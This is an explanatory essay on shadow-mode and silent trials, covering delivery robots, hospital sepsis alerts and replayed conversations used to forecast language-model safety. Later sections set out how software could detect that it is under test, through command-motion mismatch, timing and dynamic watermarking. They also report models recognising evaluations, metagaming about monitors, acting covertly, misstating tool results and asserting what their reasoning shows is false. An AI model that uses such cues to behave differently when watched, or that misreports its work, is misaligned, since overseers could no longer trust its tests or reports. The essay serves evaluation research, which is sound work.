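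The robot's makers could measure people's reactions by running the old and new software in alternate weeks on the same streets and comparing how close people come to the robot and how often they step in front of it. Leisman, Deng and colleagues used this kind of design in a hospital in *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, alternating every seven days to test automated alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

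The trial should continue long enough for people to learn how the robot behaves. Once pedestrians discover that a robot always stops, they can push in front of it, and it may hardly move. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a vehicle that did not always give way. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times while a passenger held a switch that could stop it. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger and would otherwise have been less aggressive. A visible safety operator can therefore change the reactions that a live trial is supposed to measure. The vehicle's top speed was only 0.2 m/s, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave around faster ones.

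People also adapt to whichever system is in control, and a shadow log records those adaptations. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul where delivery robots had been operating for more than a year. People consistently made way for the robots, which rarely moved aside for anyone. At the busier site, few walkers looked down at the knee-high machines, and many dodged at the last moment. If the makers shadow-tested more considerate software on these robots, it would often stop for people who were about to step aside anyway, so reviewers might score it as too timid.

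An unnecessary stop can also be more disruptive than the log indicates. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) analysed six hours of video of cleaning robots at a European airport. They describe how a robot's sudden stop can make people nearby stop too, leaving everyone unsure who should go first. In a shadow run, the person keeps walking, and the stop seems to add only a second or two of delay.

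Some reactions help the robot. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) describes a street study in which hidden operators controlled a robot that appeared uncertain. Passers-by helped it 29 times in 15.5 hours, or about once every half hour. A shadow run would record the same moments of uncertainty as failures and would not show that a stranger might have resolved them.

### Customers and fleets

Customers may change what they ask for in response to the new software. If it is faster, they might start ordering ice cream, and if it often gets stuck on a steep drive, they might ask it to wait at the gate. A shadow run tests the new software only on requests people made to the old version, so it misses these changes. Tests that replay old conversations to a new language model have the same limitation. The makers could measure the change by randomly assigning each customer to one version for several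 weeks and comparing the two groups' orders. Switching customers back and forth would give them little time to form new habits.

Copies of the same software can also get in each other's way. *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) describes a video of three driverless Waymo cars stuck on a residential street. Two had a minor collision, apparently as one pulled out of a driveway, and blocked the third. One incident can't show how common such problems are, but a shadow run would be unlikely to reveal them, because even if every robot in a fleet carried the new software in shadow mode, each copy would meet only robots driven by the old software.

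The makers can find some conflicts by comparing the paths that nearby shadow copies planned at the same moment. For example, they can see in the combined logs that 20 robots all planned to use the same narrow alley, even if each choice looks sensible alone. Learning how the robots would have resolved the conflict requires a simulation of the whole fleet or a live trial.

A small live trial may also miss the problem. If the makers install the new software on a random 10% of robots, both robots will be running it in only about 1% of encounters between two robots (10% of 10%). It would be better to install it on every robot in a few neighbourhoods and on none in the others.

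### Trusting or ignoring the output

The company may also employ operators who watch several robots remotely and approve difficult manoeuvres. These operators may rely on the software's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias, or ignore output that is right. A shadow run measures neither mistake, because the operators never see the new software's output.

Hospitals face the same problem with diagnostic software. Suppose a doctor working alone misjudges 10% of cases. With the software's advice, she misjudges 4% of the cases where the advice is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. Her overall error rate is then

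- 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6% if the software is right 90% of the time
- 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 40% = 11.2% if it is right 80% of the time

The software helps the doctor in the first case and makes her worse in the second. A silent trial can measure how often the software is right, but it can't measure the 4% or the 40%. To estimate those, researchers need to deliberately show doctors some wrong advice, preferably on past cases, where a mistake can't hurt anyone.

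Studies that show doctors an AI's output often measure only how well the doctor and AI perform together. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which three pathologists looked for cancer in 167 images of lymph node tissue. With AI assistance, their average sensitivity rose from 81.2% to 93.2%, though not significantly (*p* = 0.09), and their average time per image fell from 129 to 58 seconds. They could have saved time by directing their attention better or by checking less. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that such tools sometimes, but not always, improved clinicians' decisions.

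Staff can also ignore a system almost completely. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes a hospital system that attached short lessons to its sepsis alert. The alert fired more than 30,000 times during the study, but staff opened the lessons only 30 times, and patients did not get antibiotics any sooner. A silent test could have confirmed that the alert fired at the right moments, but it would not have shown that almost nobody would open the lessons.

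### What hospital silent trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. The large majority of those 75 reported technical measures, such as precision, recall and how well the software ranked sick patients above healthy ones. Far fewer reported checking the software's outputs against what was happening to patients on the ward, and those that did varied greatly in thoroughness. The articles also contained relatively little about how people would use the software or whether the staff affected had a say in it.

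One reason may be that no formal guidelines exist for such trials, as Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) points out. In a silent trial, researchers can't observe how staff respond to the output, because it is hidden from them, but they can still study whether staff understand the software and how it would fit into their work.

Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, designed a trial that includes some of these human factors. They planned to spend six months testing software that predicts when patients will deteriorate, in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto. The evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but are not directly responsible for patients' care while they take part. Each assessment has five steps:

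1. The trainee goes to the patient's bed and scans a code there, which ensures that the judgement comes from seeing the patient.
2. The trainee records a risk estimate before seeing the software's.
3. The tablet reveals how the software's estimate has changed over time.
4. The trainee moves the latest point on that line to the level of risk that seems right.
5. The trainee writes down the reasons for any correction.

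The second step guards against anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number they see. It also lets the researchers measure the software's influence. If a trainee first judges a child to be at low risk, sees a high estimate from the software and then chooses medium, the software has probably changed the trainee's mind. The written reasons help the researchers identify the kinds of illness the software misses.

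With about 200 admissions a month, the trial could cover up to 1,200 patients. The paper describes the planned trial but reports no results. Even a successful trial would show only how the software affects trainees' estimates, because the trial is designed to keep those estimates from affecting treatment.

### Showing some alerts and silencing others

To find out whether an alert improves treatment, researchers have to show it to some clinicians and compare the results. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that did this in the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital between August and December 2019. The researchers tested a sepsis model from Epic, an electronic health records company, and randomly divided 598 patients into two groups. For 285 of them, an alert put a flag in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist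 in the department. For the other 313, the system recorded the time of each alert but showed it to nobody.

Patients whose alerts were visible received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others (*p* = 0.039). In the 28 days after arrival, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 (*p* = 0.011). The two groups received similar amounts of antibiotics and fluids, so the alerts did not seem to cause overtreatment. Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Sepsis notification system monitored by pharmacists improves patient outcomes* reports no significant difference in in-hospital deaths (*p* = 0.086) or length of stay (*p* = 0.124).

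The researchers were measuring

- effect of showing alerts = outcome with alerts shown − outcome with alerts silenced

A silent phase shows only what happens without alerts. Comparing it with a later live phase would also show what happens with them, but the patients, staff or season might change in between. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance and in whether alerts are shown. For antibiotics, the median times differed by 0.7 hours (42 minutes).

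The Cleveland result is the combined effect of the alert and the pharmacist in one hospital. *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*, a trial with 25,668 patients in four groups, can separate the effect of alerting nurses from that of alerting prescribing clinicians. In Cleveland, the same department treated both groups, so if visible alerts made staff more watchful with every patient, the true benefit was larger than the measured one.

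A sepsis model's accuracy and its usefulness are separate questions. In Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, Tarabichi said an earlier University of Michigan study tested how Epic's model does, while his own trial tested whether a physician does better with it. Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to his trial's result, which was that the model sped up antibiotics. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that at two other emergency departments in 2023, an Epic sepsis model had a sensitivity of 14.7% within a six-hour window and a median warning time of zero minutes. Conversely, *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* describes an alert that fired before the first antibiotic order for 5,487 of 7,084 patients (77%), yet clinicians did not order antibiotics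 any sooner. These studies took place in different hospitals, so they don't prove that accuracy is irrelevant.

A much larger trial, SCREEN, tested a simple rule that triggered an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs. According to Critical Care Reviews, the rule first ran silently on wards in five Saudi hospitals, and the researchers then made its alerts visible to groups of wards in random order. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours on wards with visible alerts, compared with 6.8% on silent wards.

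The effect on deaths is harder to interpret. Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% of those on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those on silent wards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and time periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. Some adjustment was necessary because the wards switched to visible alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic, and patients in the visible phase were more than twice as likely to have COVID-19 on admission. But the apparent benefit depends on the adjustment being right. Visible alerts also came with slightly more *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause, and a silent phase could not have revealed such a harm.

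SCREEN also shows that silenced alerts can still reach staff. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 12% of the patients who triggered them on supposedly silent wards, probably in part because patients moved between wards. When staff see alerts that were meant to be silent, the two groups become more alike, which hides some of the alerts' effect. A robot company could have the same problem if its operators could open the shadow log while supervising the old software.

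### When a useful alert makes the model look worse

Staff who can see alerts may prevent the events that the software predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients in a silent phase, and 50 of them deteriorate. Another 20 deteriorate without being flagged. The hospital then shows staff the alerts for a similar group of patients, and early treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 50 flagged patients who would otherwise have deteriorated.

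| | Alerts silenced | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 | 20 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 50% | 20% |
| Share of deteriorations flagged | 71% | 50% |

The model is the same and 30 fewer patients deteriorate, but both measures of its accuracy have fallen. If the hospital retrained the model on the new records, the model might wrongly learn to rate patients like those 30 as low risk and stop flagging them.

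Silent trials have a milder version of this problem, because clinicians also prevent emergencies without help from the software. Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that some of their model's apparent false alarms may be cases where staff recognised the danger and acted. The trainees' written reasons could help identify these cases.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is if clinicians' actions determine which predictions count as correct. *The silent trial* describes a test of software for detecting obstructed kidneys in ultrasound images. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery. This was reasonable while the predictions were hidden, although surgeons' judgements vary. If surgeons had seen the predictions and operated because of them, the software would have appeared correct even when the surgery was unnecessary.

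Physicians could see the alerts from Epic's model during its validation, which could bias the results in either direction. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a blood culture and antibiotics and the patient's organ function had worsened. An alert could prompt those orders, making the patient more likely to count, or it could lead to early treatment that prevented the organ damage, making the patient less likely to count.

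A hospital can avoid these biases by continuing to silence a small random share of alerts and measuring accuracy only on those, provided it has decided when someone must speak up about a patient in danger. The delivery robot's makers could likewise silence a random share of its recorded requests to let it pass, but not its warnings to a child about to step in front of it.

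## Whether a robot can tell that it is in shadow mode

The software under test in a shadow run receives real inputs, so it gets none of the stock animations or artificial rain that can identify a simulation. But its commands have no effect, which can also reveal that it is being tested. Suppose the delivery robot's new software commands a gentle stop while the old software keeps driving. The wheel sensors will show that the robot hasn't slowed down. If the new software records its commands and can predict their effects, it has enough information to detect that something else is in control.

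A robot's inputs can spoil a shadow-mode test only if they reveal the mode, the software extracts that information, and its decisions change as a result. The evidence is strong for the first condition and much weaker for the other two.

### Comparing commands with motion

*Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action* (Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert, 2000) describes two sources of a person's awareness of what their body is doing: signals from the skin and muscles, and the commands sent to the muscles. In the comparator account, set out in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002), the brain uses a copy of each command to predict how the movement will feel and look, then compares the prediction with the actual sensory feedback. Other researchers have used this comparison to explain the sense of agency, a person's impression of controlling their own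 actions and their effects.

Robots can make the same comparison. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) had a humanoid robot watch its own arm for four minutes. About nine times a second, its software recorded whether its motors were running and whether the arm appeared to move. The software detected motion in 73% of readings when the motors were running and 11% when they weren't, compared with 2% for inanimate objects. The robot then faced a mirror, and the software classified the reflection as the robot after a single arm movement. It classified both the reflection and a person correctly in all 20 trials.

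These figures also suggest how quickly the software could detect that its arm was not following commands. Suppose the software used its commands instead of motor readings. Each time it commanded a movement and detected none, that reading would be 3.6 times as likely for an inanimate object (98%) as for its own arm (27%). Four such readings in a row, which take less than half a second, would be more than 170 times as likely for an inanimate object if the readings were independent.

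Timing is another cue. The robot arm in Stoytchev's *Self-detection in robots* (2011) made random movements until its software had learned the usual delay between a command and a visible movement. It then classified a coloured marker as part of the robot only if the marker regularly started to move after about that delay, not earlier or later. This cue could reveal a shadow run even when both versions of the delivery robot's software make the same decision. If the old version brakes for a child 0.2 seconds earlier than the new one, the robot begins to slow before the new version has sent its command.

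Only very close agreement between the old and new software would hide from a robot that it is in shadow mode. The robot that Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) tested in *Robot self/other distinction* recognised its reflection in all 100 trials, and neither another robot nor a person copying its movements fooled it. However, they expected that it would mistake a perfectly synchronised copy for itself. The old software would be such a copy if its actions always matched the new software's commands at the same moment, but the makers would learn little from a shadow run without disagreements.

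Some robots can also get information from their motors. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes a method that corrects a robot's actions using the measured state of its actuators, which can include voltage and temperature. Software with these readings could detect that a motor was warming up when the software had sent it no commands.

### How long detection takes

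A sequential likelihood-ratio test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, gives a rough estimate. Suppose the new software commands braking at 0.2 m/s² while the old software holds a steady speed, and each acceleration reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². For each reading, the test divides its probability if the robot is ignoring the command by its probability if the robot is obeying. It adds the natural logarithm of this ratio to a running total. If the robot is ignoring the command, the average amount of evidence per reading is

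- *d*² / (2*σ*²) = 0.2² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.08

where *d* is the mismatch and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise.

To keep both kinds of error at about 1%, the test stops when the total reaches ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, in either direction. Since it reaches the wrong limit 1% of the time, the average total at the end is 98% of 4.6, or 4.5. The test therefore needs about 56 readings on average (4.5 / 0.08), which take about 6 seconds at ten readings per second.

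| What the robot does | Readings needed on average | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores an emergency stop of 3 m/s² | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| Ignores gentle braking of 0.2 m/s² | 56 | 6 seconds |
| Differs from the command by 0.1 m/s² | 225 | 23 seconds |
| Differs by 0.2 m/s², but only 5% of the time | About 1,100 | Nearly 2 minutes |
| Differs by 0.2 m/s², with strongly correlated noise | About 1,100 | Nearly 2 minutes |

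Once the usual braking delay has passed, an ignored emergency stop produces 18 units of evidence in one reading, nearly four times the limit. Small mismatches take much longer to detect because the evidence depends on the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch quadruples the detection time.

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.9 between successive errors, as might happen when the robot crosses a long patch of rough paving. Each reading then mostly repeats the previous error, so the robot needs (1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 19 readings to get as much information as one independent reading would provide. Software that ignored the correlation would decide sooner but be wrong more often.

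A constant disturbance can be even worse. On a pavement that falls by 1 metre in 50, gravity accelerates the robot forward at about 0.2 m/s². Software that can't measure or compensate for the slope could not distinguish its effect from that of an ignored command to brake gently, however many readings it took.

The calculation also assumes that the software can predict what the robot will do when it ignores a command. The old software's behaviour is less predictable than a steady speed, so detection would usually take longer. But the software's decisions might change well before it reached 99% certainty. With 10% error rates, the test needs only 22 readings.

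Skilled movement that the software never commanded is better evidence of another controller than an ignored command alone. An ignored command to brake could also mean that the brakes have failed, but a robot with failed brakes would not then stop neatly at the next kerb.

The software can detect that a command has failed only after sending it, so the failure can't influence the decision to send that command. This limits the damage to the test. If the two versions have agreed closely since the start of the run, the new software's first emergency stop is probably similar to the one it would have made if it had been controlling the robot. This is less certain for its later decisions.

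### Adding a signal and looking for it

Software could detect shadow mode, even when the two versions agree, by adding a small random signal to its own commands and checking whether its sensor readings contain that signal. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, developed this method to detect false sensor data. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during each attack, so operators saw nothing wrong. If the controller had added a random signal that the attacker didn't know, the replayed readings would not have contained it.

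The method uses two tests. In the first, the controller subtracts the predicted effect of its ordinary command from the measured result, which should leave noise plus the added signal. In the second, it also subtracts the signal's predicted effect, which should leave only the noise. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that, over unlimited time, false readings can pass both tests only if the average power of the distortion is zero.

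The same tests would reveal a shadow run. Suppose the new software adds a random signal with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² to its acceleration commands, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², as before. Their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) are 0.04 and 0.25.

| | Variance before subtracting the signal | Variance after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| New software in control | 0.29 | 0.25 |
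| Shadow run, with the two versions otherwise in agreement | 0.25 | 0.29 |

In the shadow run, the signal never reached the wheels, so subtracting it adds variance instead of removing it. The average evidence per reading is again 0.08, so detection would take roughly 56 readings even if the versions agreed about everything else. A slope can't produce the same pattern as the signal, because the signal keeps changing direction. But the tests still need a good model of the robot's surroundings. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) shows that persistent disturbances such as wind can invalidate the tests, and corrects for them by including them in the model.

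Watermarking also works on small vehicles. In *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019), Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues extended the tests to vehicles whose dynamics change as they move, and detected replayed readings in simulation. *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) describes an experiment with a real rover, a tenth the size of a car, on a 38.8-metre track. The rover travelled at up to 1.8 m/s, about the speed of a delivery robot. The researchers needed 100 earlier runs to calibrate the tests. When they started replaying old sensor readings after 15 seconds, the tests detected the attack.

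Some learned controllers choose their actions partly at random, and the random part could serve as a watermark for detecting shadow mode if the software remembered it. Few engineers would add a watermark to driving software for that purpose. The makers can also use a watermark to check that the new software's outputs are disconnected. If they add a signal to its commands and find it in the robot's motion, they have not fully disconnected the outputs.

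### What different systems can extract

Research on broken robot joints comes closest to a direct test of whether software can learn to detect ignored commands. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. When a joint locked, the model kept issuing commands that suited the task but no longer had the intended effect. The researchers left this model unchanged and added a second network, which received each joint's last 16 steps of commands and responses. The second network learned to predict how far the joints and the hand would really move, and to correct the commands accordingly.

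The second network received no information about which joint had failed. When the researchers locked a joint whose failure was not in the training data, the network raised the success rate from 24.8% to 59.3% across 28 simulated tasks. A network of the same size that used the history without treating each joint separately reached 41.9%. A short record of commands and responses was therefore enough to detect that a joint was not following commands and to partly compensate, even when training had not included that joint's failure.

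However, the second network was trained on arms with locked joints, and software trained only on a healthy robot has less reason to learn the comparison. A shadow run also differs from a fault because every actuator works but follows another controller's commands.

The robot's makers can get a first idea of the risk from the type of software they are testing.

| System | What it can compare | When it could detect a shadow run |
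|---|---|---|
| Network that receives one camera frame at a time | Nothing, unless its inputs include its last command | Rarely, and only from unusual scenes |
| Policy with memory | Several seconds of commands and motion | Within seconds of a clear disagreement, if it has learned the comparison |
| Language model directing a robot | The intended and actual result of each command | At the first command that visibly fails |

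A single-frame network that has no record of its commands can't compare them with their results. It might still respond to a scene that its own driving would never produce, such as a child half a metre ahead while the robot is at full speed. If engineers give it the current acceleration and its last command as inputs, it can make a crude comparison.

*Symmetry-Guided Memory Augmentation for Efficient Locomotion Learning* (2025) describes four-legged robots trained to cope with a range of joint failures. Robots without memory moved too cautiously in general, while those with memory could infer which situation they were in and compensate for the bad joint.

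A language model that directs a robot may be designed to check the results of its commands. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) proposes that the model check whether the robot accepted a command, whether the action ended, whether its physical effect holds and whether the user has what they wanted. In one example, the grasping software reports success, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf, so the model looks from another side and tries again.

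In a shadow run, the makers have to decide what reply the model receives to its commands. If the reply reports success, it won't match the camera images. If it reports failure, the model will try again or start looking for a fault, and the rest of the run will show how it handles broken equipment instead of how it delivers groceries. In both cases the run is of little use, even if the model never concludes that it is in a test.

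If the policy has memory, the robot's makers can check whether that memory contains information about being in shadow mode. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes training a small network, known as a probe, to predict properties such as the cube's size from the policy's memory. Nobody had given the policy those properties, so it would have had to infer them by handling the cube. The delivery robot's makers could train a probe to distinguish shadow runs from live ones. Both sets of runs should contain the same scenes and movements, or the probe may learn to recognise the old software's driving style instead.

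A successful probe would show that the memory contains the information, but not that the policy uses it. In *A match does not make a sense*, Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius (2019) argue similarly that for infants and robots, detecting a match between a prediction and an observation is not enough for a sense of agency, because one can detect the match without representing one's own action as the cause.

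An unsuccessful probe is also weak evidence that a robot cannot tell it is in shadow mode. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its written reasoning. Ten simple probes and two other families of methods all failed to predict the sign reliably from the model's internal activity, even though the model relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The experiment used text, and a robot's memory of its commands might be easier or harder to read.

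### Whether detection changes decisions

Experiments on people show that a mismatch can affect behaviour without anyone noticing it. Blakemore and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved a robotic arm with their left hand, and a second arm stroked their right palm with foam. Delays of up to 300 milliseconds between the two movements made the touch feel more ticklish, but none of the participants noticed the delays.

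Software can respond in a similar way. In a shadow run, a controller can keep strengthening a command because the command has no effect, a malfunction called integral windup. This changes the controller's decisions even though nothing in it represents a test. The makers should rule out this kind of malfunction before they attribute a change to the robot recognizing that it is in shadow mode.

People can also miss a mismatch that is plain in the data. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) asked 17 people to steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. In half the trials, the computer ignored key presses that would have turned the dot the wrong way. When the dot responded after a delay of 400 or 700 milliseconds, participants felt more in control in those trials, apparently because they reached the square sooner. *Goals rather than predictions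 determine the sense of agency* takes this challenge to the comparator account further, as its title suggests. A language model that judged its control by results could make the same mistake if the old software was still controlling the robot and delivering the groceries competently.

There is mixed evidence that language models behave differently when they recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which the effect on answers was small at most. What a model writes is also an unreliable measure of what it recognises. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, only 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of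 cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Alt's count of suspicion in *SayDo* may likewise be too low.

None of these experiments compared a robot's decisions in shadow mode with its decisions in control. The delivery robot's makers could do so in a simulator. In half of the runs, the new software would drive for a minute, and in the other half it would shadow the old software. A simulated child would then step out in front of the robot, with the same scene, position and speed in every run. Only the software's record of its earlier commands and their results would differ, so any consistent difference in its first decision after that must come from the record. The result might not carry over to the street if the software also detects that it is in a simulator.

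Software that has always trained with working actuators has never been rewarded for behaving especially well when they don't respond. It may behave oddly in a shadow run because the situation is unfamiliar, but there is no particular reason for it to look safer. The risk that it will is greater if the makers run many rounds of shadow testing and each time keep the version that disagrees least often with the old one. They could end up selecting software that copies the old version whenever its own commands have no effect, but drives differently once it is in control.

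### Hiding shadow mode from the software

The makers can try to remove the cue, but each way of doing so changes what they are testing. The simplest way is to give the new software the action the robot carried out as if it were the software's own last action, so that the record of commands matches the motion. This removes the mismatch if the software's only memory is its last action. A policy with a richer memory may still retain traces of the command it chose, and a language model's history would contain commands it never gave.

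This remedy can also hide disagreements. Suppose the new software avoids jerky movements by setting each command to 80% of the last action plus 20% of the action it now calculates is best. A child appears, and the new software calculates that the robot should brake at 2 m/s². If it were in control, its command would reach 1.8 m/s² after ten steps, or one second. In the shadow run, the old software doesn't brake, so the makers report a last action of zero at every step, and the new software's command never exceeds 0.4 m/s². If the log records a disagreement only when the two commands differ by at least 0.5 m/s², it will not record this one.

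Learned policies can depend on such inputs just as directly. In *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026), researchers altered the clock signal supplied to two robot policies and changed nothing else about the policies. The timing of the robots' actions shifted with the clock.

Short episodes limit how much evidence a robot can gather. With a mismatch of 0.2 m/s² and independent noise, the best possible guess after two seconds (20 readings) would still be right 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If an episode included an emergency stop that was ignored, the robot could tell that it was in shadow mode. Short episodes also leave out decisions that depend on earlier events, such as slowing down for a child who walked behind a van ten seconds earlier.

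To make episodes short, the makers have to restart the software or clear its memory. If the software then needs two seconds to work out which way nearby pedestrians are walking, restarting it every six seconds makes a third of the log unusable. The makers could start several copies at different times so that one is always ready, but this takes more computing power. Some tasks depend heavily on memory. In *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, a policy with memory succeeded 81.2% and 97.3% of the time on two tasks that required careful timing, compared with 0.5% and 3.7% without memory in either training or testing. A restart removes memory only briefly, so it should reduce performance less.

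A restart can itself be a cue, because a robot in ordinary use rarely starts up at walking speed in the middle of a crossing. Loading the last few seconds of sensor data into the software's memory would make the start look more natural. But the makers would have to fill in the commands for those seconds too, which brings back the problems of reporting someone else's actions.

Restarts also don't help if the software keeps learning during the run. Many people who lose an arm feel at first that they can still move it, but this ability often fades, which Blakemore and colleagues explain by the brain learning that its commands move nothing. Driving software that updates its predictions during a shadow run could similarly learn that its brakes do nothing. The mismatch would disappear, but what the software learned would remain as a trace of the shadow run, and it would misjudge the brakes if its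 makers later gave it control. The makers should therefore switch off learning during the run or discard whatever the software has learned.

In the Darmstadt method, the virtual car appears to brake when the software commands it, so the mismatch disappears until the next virtual car starts. If the software keeps its memory from the previous virtual car, the car's speed might seem to jump from 10 to 20 m/s. Clearing the memory at each new start prevents this, but software with a good model of traffic could still detect that other drivers ignore the virtual car.

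The makers can check whether detecting shadow mode affects their software's decisions by comparing similar scenes before and after the first clear mismatch in each run. If the new software brakes for pedestrians at the same distance in both groups, detection is probably not affecting that decision much. If the distances differ, they should give more weight to the decisions before the mismatch and repeat the comparison with the memory cleared to see whether the difference disappears.

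## Replaying real use to test language models and agents

A robot in a shadow run can detect that its commands move nothing. A language model that answers questions in a chat has no wheels to check, so engineers can give a new model a real conversation, let it write the next reply and never send that reply to anyone. They don't need to do this live. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it with past ChatGPT conversations. The method, deployment simulation, is a shadow run carried out after the event, with the old model as the acting controller. It has five steps:

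1. Engineers choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes its own reply to the message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each known kind of misbehaviour, another language model grades the replies using fixed instructions. The share it flags is the forecast for the new model.
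5. After release, the same grader scores the new model's real conversations, and engineers compare the result with the forecast.

Engineers delete the rest of the conversation because the user's next message responds to the old model's reply. The replay therefore lasts for only one reply, much as a virtual car in the Darmstadt method has a limited lifetime. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

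They applied the method to four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and software removed identifying details first. The sample left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those.

### Whether the model recognises a replay

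Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in three ways. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation and judged whether it came from a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Third, they measured metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about scoring or supervision that lies outside the scenario. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, for example by reasoning about whether a monitor will catch it breaking a rule.

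| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges it to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. The traditional tests were easy to recognise by their format. For example, some used exam-style questions or included a request for a file named "solution.py".

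A model's unprompted writing gives only a lower bound on its awareness. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that what the model can recognise when asked is closer to an upper bound. Replays came close to real use on both kinds of measure, which is encouraging because the two bounds complement each other.

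However, in this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own past conversations. A new model instead continues conversations containing another model's replies, much as a robot in shadow mode senses movements it didn't command. The forecasts for GPT-5.4, which continued GPT-5.2's conversations, partly test whether this mismatch matters. GPT-5.4's reasoning included a statement that it was in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 after release. The mismatch did not seem to make such statements much more common, but the model may have recognised the evaluation more often than its reasoning showed.

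### How good the forecasts were

The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. It revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. The table shows two of the better forecasts and two of the worse ones, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
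| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

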